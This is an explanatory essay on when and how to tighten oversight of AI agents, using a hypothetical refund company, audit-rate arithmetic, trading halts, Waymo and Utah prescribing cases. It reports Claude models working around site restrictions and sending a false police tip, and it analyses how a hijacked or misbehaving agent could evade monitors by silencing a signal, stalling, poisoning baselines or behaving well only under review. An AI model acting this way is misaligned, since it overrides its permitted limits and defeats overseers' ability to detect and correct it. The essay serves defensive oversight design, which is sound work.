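People loosen checks that interrupt them often. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also reported that 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about commands. Harmless prompts may not have been the reason, since some users may have just wanted to work faster.

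Auto mode partly addresses this problem by suspending users' broadest exceptions, which would otherwise let commands skip the classifier. The refund company could similarly suspend its staff's exceptions whenever an alarm tightens oversight.

The oversight system could also limit how much any one alarm affects. If strange messages from one group of customers tighten oversight only for those customers, an outsider can't slow everyone's refunds by sending more such messages. This matters most when an alarm stops the agent completely, because anyone who can trigger the alarm can then shut the agent down. But a narrow response may miss an attack that has already spread to other accounts.

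### Triggers the agent can't alter

The company can tie some triggers to facts recorded outside the agent, such as a new model version, tool or permission. These triggers don't rely on inferences from the agent's behaviour, so neither an agent nor an outsider can avoid them by looking normal. Outsiders can't use them to cause false alarms either.

Such triggers respond only to changes that someone records, so they miss both a fraudster who uses existing tools and an unannounced update to the language model. The company can reduce the risk of missing an update by requiring a fixed model version in its contract and having software check the version each day.

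The log also has to be protected from the agent. An agent that manages software may be able to install a tool or change its own permissions, so a separate system that it can't edit should record these events.

If engineers change something every working day and each change tightens oversight for two days, oversight will hardly ever loosen, and managers will want to exempt minor changes. It is better to decide beforehand which changes should tighten oversight. For example, adding any tool that can delete data or move money might qualify, while a new colour scheme for the staff dashboard might not.

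### Freezing the reference period

A frozen reference period prevents an adversary from gradually changing what counts as normal. Suppose one kind of claim grows by 5% a week, and the trigger fires when the weekly number reaches three times its reference level. With a frozen reference, the trigger fires after 23 weeks. If the reference is instead the average of the previous eight weeks, each weekly number is only about 1.24 times the reference, so the trigger never fires.

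One weakness of freezing the reference data is that it preserves any poisoning already there. Staff can check a random sample before freezing. If 1% of the data is bad, a sample of 300 examples has a 95% chance of including at least one bad example, though staff would still have to recognise it as bad. Checking that many takes the refund company's staff a day and a half.

The other weakness of a fixed reference is that legitimate changes also build up. If a company's business doubles, the comparison will eventually set off constant alarms, and staff will have good reason to ignore them. A reasonable compromise is to run two comparisons, one with recent weeks to detect sudden changes and one with a frozen period to detect slow ones. People would update the frozen period only after checking the new data.

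*Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that commonly used drift detectors miss some real drift even when the data is clean. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) presents a detector that limits the influence of poisoned examples as it learns. This helps when a frozen reference isn't practical, but the detector must then distinguish poisoned data from real change, which is difficult.

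### Several signals at once

Several signals are harder to suppress than one, but the benefit depends on how the company combines them. Suppose three signals each catch 60% of harmful actions and have a false alarm rate of 5%, and their errors are independent.

| Rule for flagging an action | Harmful actions caught | False alarms per 10,000 harmless actions | Harmful actions caught if an adversary silences one signal |
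|---|---|---|---|
| Any one signal fires | 94% | 1,426 | 84% |
| At least two fire | 65% | 73 | 36% |
| All three fire | 22% | 1 | 0% |

Requiring the signals to agree greatly reduces false alarms, including those an adversary deliberately causes through a single signal. But it also makes suppression easier. If all three signals must fire, an adversary only has to silence one. The company could tighten oversight of irreversible actions when any one signal fires, and require agreement for everything else.

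*TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) tested a combination of three signals on image classifiers: the overall strength of the classifier's evidence, how close its decision is to changing, and whether its predictions change when the image is mirrored or cropped. Against attacks on the classifier, the combination had a higher average AUROC than 15 other detectors on all four models tested. Several of those detectors performed close to chance on at least one model, and they failed on different models, which is a good reason not to rely on a single signal.

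The attacks in the test targeted only the classifier, so a determined adversary who also targeted the detector could make the test harder. All three signals came from the same classifier, so one change to an image could affect them all, and the figures in the table would then be too optimistic. At the refund company, the agent's stated confidence, written reasoning and trajectory all come from the agent. The courier's delivery records, the bank's payment records and the change log come from other systems, so an adversary who controls the agent would have to interfere with each of them separately.

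### Release only by a person

If only a person can loosen oversight, an adversary can't restore the agent's freedom just by staying quiet until a timer runs out. A rule that loosens oversight automatically after good results has a similar weakness to a timer, because an agent that behaves well only under close review would pass it. A person can also refuse to loosen oversight until someone explains what caused the alarm.

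This defence depends on that person's judgment. After the supplier fails, thousands of refunds may be waiting, and the easiest way to clear them is to declare the danger over. An adversary can make this more likely by causing repeated false alarms, because staff learn to ignore them. The company can give the decision to someone who isn't responsible for the backlog, and have them record what caused the alarm and why it no longer applies. It can also keep the audit rate higher for some weeks after release, to test whether the agent still behaves well without close review.

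### The minimum audit rate

Random audits are the defence that depends least on guessing what an adversary will do. If staff audit each action with probability $p$, the chance that they audit at least one of $k$ harmful actions is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If staff audit 2% of actions at random, they have a 64% chance of auditing at least one harmful action when there are 50, but only a 2% chance when there is one.

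| Audit rate | Audits a day at the refund company | 1 harmful action | 10 | 50 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1% | 10% | 39% | 78% |
| 2% | 200 | 2% | 18% | 64% | 95% |
| 5% | 500 | 5% | 40% | 92% | More than 99.9% |

A random audit is equally likely to catch a harmful action however ordinary the action looks to a detector. At a 2% audit rate, the first harmful action audited will, on average, be the adversary's fiftieth. If each is a $60 refund, the company has lost about $3,000 by then. Random audits and the adversary's need to look ordinary therefore work well together against repeated small harms, because looking ordinary keeps each loss small and the audits limit how long the losses continue.

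The table's figures hold only if reviewers recognise every harmful action they audit. If they catch 70% of the harmful actions they examine, the chance of catching at least one of 50 at a 2% audit rate falls from 64% to 51%. If they catch only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that testers refused in Anthropic's trial, the chance falls to 13%. The agent must also be unable to predict which actions will be audited, or it could behave differently when it expects an audit. Software outside the agent should therefore select those actions at random after the agent has acted.

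A uniform audit rate gives almost no protection against a single catastrophic action. The company can improve the odds by auditing dangerous kinds of action more often. Suppose 100 of its 10,000 daily actions can permanently delete records. If staff audit half of these and spend their other 150 reviews on the remaining 9,900 actions, a harmful deletion has a 50% chance of being audited instead of 2%, while the rate for everything else falls only to 1.5%. The audit must happen before the deletion becomes permanent, so the company also has to delay deletions long enough for staff to check them.

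At the refund company, auditing a random 2% of all actions would use all 200 daily reviews and leave none for the actions that detectors flag. Auditing 1% would leave 100 reviews for flagged actions, but would lower the chance of auditing at least one of 50 harmful actions from 64% to 39%. Whatever rate the company chooses, staff shouldn't stop the random audits when alarms increase, because an adversary could then use false alarms to disable the one check that doesn't depend on the signals.

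## Should the decision to tighten be automatic or left to people?

For most sudden changes, software should tighten oversight first, and a named person should then decide how long it stays tight. A fixed rule takes effect quickly, and nobody can stop it by arguing against it. People know things about the situation that the people who wrote the rule didn't foresee, but this knowledge matters more for loosening oversight than for the first response.

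### The case for a fixed rule

Speed matters most when software does damage faster than people can work out what is wrong. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against Knight Capital, an American trading firm, describes how the firm opened on August 1, 2012 with new software on seven of its eight order servers and old code on the eighth. Knight's systems had already sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but nobody acted on them. The faulty server then made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made it worse. A limit on the size of the firm's position could have stopped the trading before anyone understood the fault.

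A rule also protects people from talking themselves out of tightening oversight later. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that the best plan made in advance may stop looking best when the time comes to carry it out, so a policymaker who is free to reconsider can end up worse off than one bound by a rule. A manager with a backlog of refunds knows that tighter oversight will delay them but can only guess at the errors it might prevent, so it is easy to decide each time that the alarm is probably false. People who write a rule in a quiet week can make the decision without that pressure.

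Evidence also suggests that formulas often predict better than experts. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) compared the two in 136 studies, mainly in medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in a third to a half of the studies, while experts did substantially better in 6 to 16%.

### The case for human judgement

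The psychologist Paul Meehl, who favoured formulas, gave the classic example of when to overrule one. A formula might predict very well whether a professor will go to the cinema on a given evening, but anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore it. Such exceptions are more common when the world has changed. Suppose requests about missing deliveries triple because the courier's website is showing the wrong status, and the parcels are arriving on time. An automatic trigger would tighten oversight of refunds, but a member of staff who reads five messages and calls the courier can see that this wouldn't help. The studies that favour formulas mostly concern settled tasks, such as diagnosis, so they are weaker evidence about new conditions.

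People can also choose a response that fits the cause. If the new account tool is deleting data, the company should stop account edits and leave refunds alone. A rule can do this only if someone has already connected that signal to that response. But managers under pressure may treat every alarm as an exception that justifies overriding the rule.

### What trading halts show

Proposals for AI circuit breakers cite stock exchanges' trading halts as a model. American exchanges adopted market-wide halts in 1988, after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in one day in October 1987. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7%, and again if it falls 13%. A 20% fall closes the market for the day. In 1987, Hong Kong left the decision to the leaders of its exchange, who closed the market for the rest of the week. Prices fell 33% on the day it reopened. They might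 have fallen as far without the closure, but investors had spent four days unable to sell and unsure what the exchange would do next.

China's circuit-breaker rule failed almost immediately. From January 2016, a move of 5% in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% closed the market for the day. The index passed both thresholds on January 4, the first trading day under the rule, and again on January 7, within half an hour of the opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

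The usual explanation is the magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell because they fear that a halt will lock them in. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) shows in theory that traders who need to sell today may bring their sales forward, which makes prices more volatile and the halt more likely. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a later model and also finds that a breaker raises the chance that prices reach its threshold.

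China's experience fits these models, since prices took only a few minutes after each 15-minute pause to fall from the first threshold to the second. China's regulator blamed a magnet effect when it suspended the rule. But investors had other reasons to sell, including a weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. The index lost about a fifth of its value that January, and much of the fall came after the suspension.

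American evidence supports automatic halts. The 7% threshold stopped trading on four days in March 2020, and the market never fell as far as the 13% threshold. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Its members had helped design and run the system, and four halts are a small sample, but the contrast with China suggests that the spacing between thresholds matters. China's two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with six in the United States, so traders in China who still held shares when the market reopened had very little time to sell.

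Later designs are narrower. Since 2013, American exchanges have kept each share's price within a band around its recent average. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share alone stops for five minutes. There can still be many halts at once. On August 24, 2015, there were nearly 1,300 in 471 shares and funds. Traders who price a fund by looking at the shares it holds couldn't do so while some of those shares were halted, so the halts made prices less reliable when traders most needed reliable prices.

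Two lessons carry over to AI agents. Oversight levels need to be far enough apart that the first response has time to work, and many narrow responses can interfere with each other. The magnet effect carries over only in part, because it depends on people or agents who know about the threshold and gain by acting before it is reached. Customers who hear that the refund company freezes payments at $10,000 a day would hurry to claim, and agents that trade in a market could learn to rush in the same way. A single company's agent that doesn't know about the trigger has no reason to rush.

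The comparison with market halts also fails because an exchange works from one public number that it records exactly, and no such number exists for an agent's fitness for new conditions. A market halt can end after a set time because it is meant to give traders time to think and find buyers, but waiting 15 minutes doesn't fix a faulty account tool.

### Two cases where people tightened oversight

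Recent decisions to restrict AI systems provide a better test. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Claude submitted real forms and worked around site restrictions, and that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations. In one July case, a Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable.

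An automatic rule wouldn't have shortened that delay by itself, because a rule can't respond to an event that nobody has recorded. A trigger would have needed three measurements:

- whether the agent sent information to a site or only read it
- whether the site was on a list of those that the test was meant to change
- whether the agent tried another route after a site had refused it

Normally no messages go to unlisted sites, so a single one could raise the alarm without weeks of data. Telling messages apart from other activity is harder, because typing into a search box also sends information to a site.

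Anthropic has built one trigger of this kind. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a testing environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. But internet access isn't unexpected in an evaluation that includes it, so the police tip wouldn't meet that criterion. A score for unusual behaviour might miss it too. When Anthropic assessed separate incidents during cybersecurity tests, it found that its models never deviated from trying to solve their assigned exercises. Their actions were harmful because the targets were real.

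People at Anthropic chose a broader restriction than an automatic trigger probably would have. After a number of incidents, the company imposed a ban that covered all its internal evaluations, including those in which nothing had gone wrong. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that, in an earlier response, the company moved teams to other work and required each to meet security criteria before returning.

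California restricted Waymo faster. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three of the company's driverless cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on November 5, 2026. Six days later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from freeways. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes repeated drives into work zones and a widely shared video of a car trying to pass a police traffic break, in which officers hold back the traffic behind them. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, so a trigger based on crash counts would not have activated.

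A better trigger would have counted entries into closed lanes, but the cars couldn't supply that count reliably. A car that recognises a closure would normally stay out of it, so a car that enters one has probably not recognised it and won't record the entry. The trigger would have needed an independent record, such as the highway agency's list of closures, to compare with each car's position. It could then have kept the whole fleet off that stretch of road within minutes of the first entry, perhaps before the second and third cars arrived. It would still miss roadworks that start early or move.

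The officials treated the work zones and the police traffic break as one pattern, whereas this trigger, a count of closed-lane entries, would have counted only the work zones. Waymo then went further than the state required and paused its freeway rides nationwide. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where the company had offered these rides, including three outside California.

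The state's restriction stays until Waymo corrects the problems that caused it, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. But this was Waymo's second halt to freeway rides in 2026, so people had already decided once that year that it was safe to resume. Both cases suggest that automatic triggers would have helped most in the first minutes, and that their value would have depended on records set up beforehand.

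### A schedule that only loosens

Utah's pilot for first-time acne prescriptions does the opposite, fixing only the steps towards less oversight. Nolla Health's AI system chooses among preapproved skin treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. The system then prescribes alone in a stage of 500 patients, with a physician reviewing its decisions daily. After that, physicians review a weekly sample. The article gives no condition that would return the system to an earlier stage.

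The legal terms make a return to closer review slower than it could be. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which covers Nolla's pilot, allows changes to the safety protocol only if every party signs, including the company. Under the earlier agreement with Doctronic, the Office's director could amend the protocol in writing. That agreement also let the state end the pilot at any time and for any reason, but officials may put off such a large step when they only want closer review.

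The two agreements also treat a change in the law differently. If the parties can't agree on new terms, Doctronic's agreement ends as of the day the new law took effect. Nolla's old terms stay in force until the parties sign an amendment or agree that they can't reach one. A change in the law would make a good automatic trigger because it is easy to detect and may change which prescriptions are right.

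Critics have objected to schedules that loosen human review over time. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, told the state that early review followed by independent AI action makes human review "episodic rather than continuous". In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state about Doctronic's pilot, and KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* reports that the board asked for a suspension while medical professionals reviewed the arrangement. The pilot was still in its first phase, with a physician checking every decision. The Utah Department of Commerce replied a day later, in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), that the company must show consistent safety before the next phase. That condition governs when review can loosen, but it doesn't cover a system that gets worse afterwards.

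A rule for returning to daily review would be simple to write. Nolla reports that clinicians agree with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. Suppose that physicians review 20 prescriptions a week in the last stage, and that daily review resumes if they disagree with four or more of them. At a true agreement rate of 96%, daily review would resume by chance about once every two and a half years. If agreement fell to 86%, it would resume after about three weeks on average. Three weeks is slow, so daily review should also resume after recorded changes, such as a new version of the AI model or new treatment guidelines. A safety recall calls for a narrower response: removing that treatment from the list at once.

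The first stage can't replace such a rule. Even if physicians agreed with all of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 3%. Data from the patients in that stage also can't show anything about a change that comes six months later.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, the most detailed law on this subject, requires oversight that can respond to changing conditions but leaves open whether software or a person starts the response. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess people's credit. They would probably not apply to an agent that handles refunds, but could apply to an AI system that prescribes medicine, as part of a medical device.

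| Part of the Act | Who must act | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Companies that develop the system, and those that use it | Oversight "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". People must be able to detect anomalies and to stop the system in a safe state. |
| Article 26 | Companies that use the system ("deployers") | Give oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. Monitor the system. If there is reason to think that it presents a risk, suspend its use and tell the developer and the authorities without undue delay. |
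| Article 72 | Companies that develop the system ("providers") | Collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use. |
| Article 73 | Providers | Report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, and sooner in the gravest cases. |

Because Article 14 ties oversight to context, a level of oversight that stays the same after the context changes is hard to defend. The duty to suspend is narrower, since it begins only when a deployer has reason to think there is a risk. A company that measures little may go a long time without such a reason. Drift detectors and audits would provide one earlier, and a company that ignored its own alarm would probably struggle to argue that it had no reason to suspect a risk. The 15 days for reporting also start only when a company becomes aware of an incident, so the deadline would not shorten a two-month period in which nobody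 noticed the problem.

The 2024 text set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. A company should therefore take its date from the current consolidated text.

### Tighten first, then ask a person

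The middle course is for software to tighten oversight immediately but reversibly, and for a named person to then confirm, extend or lift the restriction. This allows a fast response while leaving judgements about context to a person. It is also harder to evade by stalling, because the restriction is already in force while people argue about it.

Whether to act before asking depends on how likely the alarm is to be right. Let $p$ be the chance that the alarm is real, $s$ the amount that tightening saves each hour if it is, and $c$ the amount it costs each hour if it isn't. Acting first is better when

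$$p\,s > (1-p)\,c$$

Suppose an alarm about deleted account entries would block all edits at the refund company. The block saves $900 an hour if the alarm is real and costs $100 an hour if it is false. Blocking edits before staff respond is then worthwhile if the chance of a real alarm is above 10%. This threshold doesn't depend on how long staff take to respond, because a longer delay increases the loss from waiting and the cost of a needless block in the same proportion.

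The company also has to decide what happens if the named person doesn't answer. A restriction that lapses by itself may end before anyone has checked the cause, but if it never lapses, one false alarm on a holiday weekend could block harmless edits for three days. A sensible default is to keep the restriction and pass the decision to a second person after a few hours. Whoever decides needs authority over the system, which Article 26 requires for high-risk uses. To help them judge the cause, the alert should include the signal, some of the cases behind it and any recent changes to the agent's tools or rules.

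### Stopping an agent halfway

The most serious problem with acting first is that an agent stopped in the middle of critical work can leave things worse than if it had finished. Suppose the refund agent is moving 5,000 customers' records to a new database and has deleted half of the old copies. If the block takes effect then, neither database is complete and staff can't answer anyone's questions. Stopping can also be unsafe for other people. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's waiting cars got in the way of fire crews.

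This adds a cost that doesn't depend on how long the block lasts. If $K$ is the one-off cost of a needless interruption and $D$ is the number of hours before a person responds, acting first is better when

$$p\,s\,D > (1-p)\,(c\,D + K)$$

With the same hourly figures, a 30% chance that the alarm is real, and a $2,000 cost for an interruption, acting before staff respond saves money only if they would take more than seven hours. If someone on duty can answer in ten minutes, the software should call them and leave the agent running. The formula assumes that harm builds up steadily, so it doesn't apply to an agent that may be about to do something irreversible.

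But designers can make interruptions much cheaper. Databases have long grouped changes into transactions, which take effect either completely or not at all. An agent's work can have similar stopping points. The agent could move the records in batches of 50 and delete each old batch only after software has checked the new one. A trigger would then block new batches but let the current one finish. If this cut the cost of an interruption from $2,000 to $200, acting before staff respond would be worth the cost whenever they needed more than about 40 minutes.

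Stopping points have to be set from outside the agent and have a time limit. Otherwise a hijacked agent could keep putting off the stop by always being in the middle of something critical. If the current action is the suspected harm, as with edits by the faulty account tool, the software should block it immediately.

Some work can't be interrupted safely. An agent directing ambulances can't pause between calls, and someone may die if it drops one. Automatic tightening can still remove the agent's power to change its own rules or take ambulances out of service, while it keeps answering calls and a trained dispatcher joins it. This is possible only if a dispatcher is on duty, so an organisation that can't safely interrupt its agent has to pay for people to stand by, even in weeks when nothing changes.
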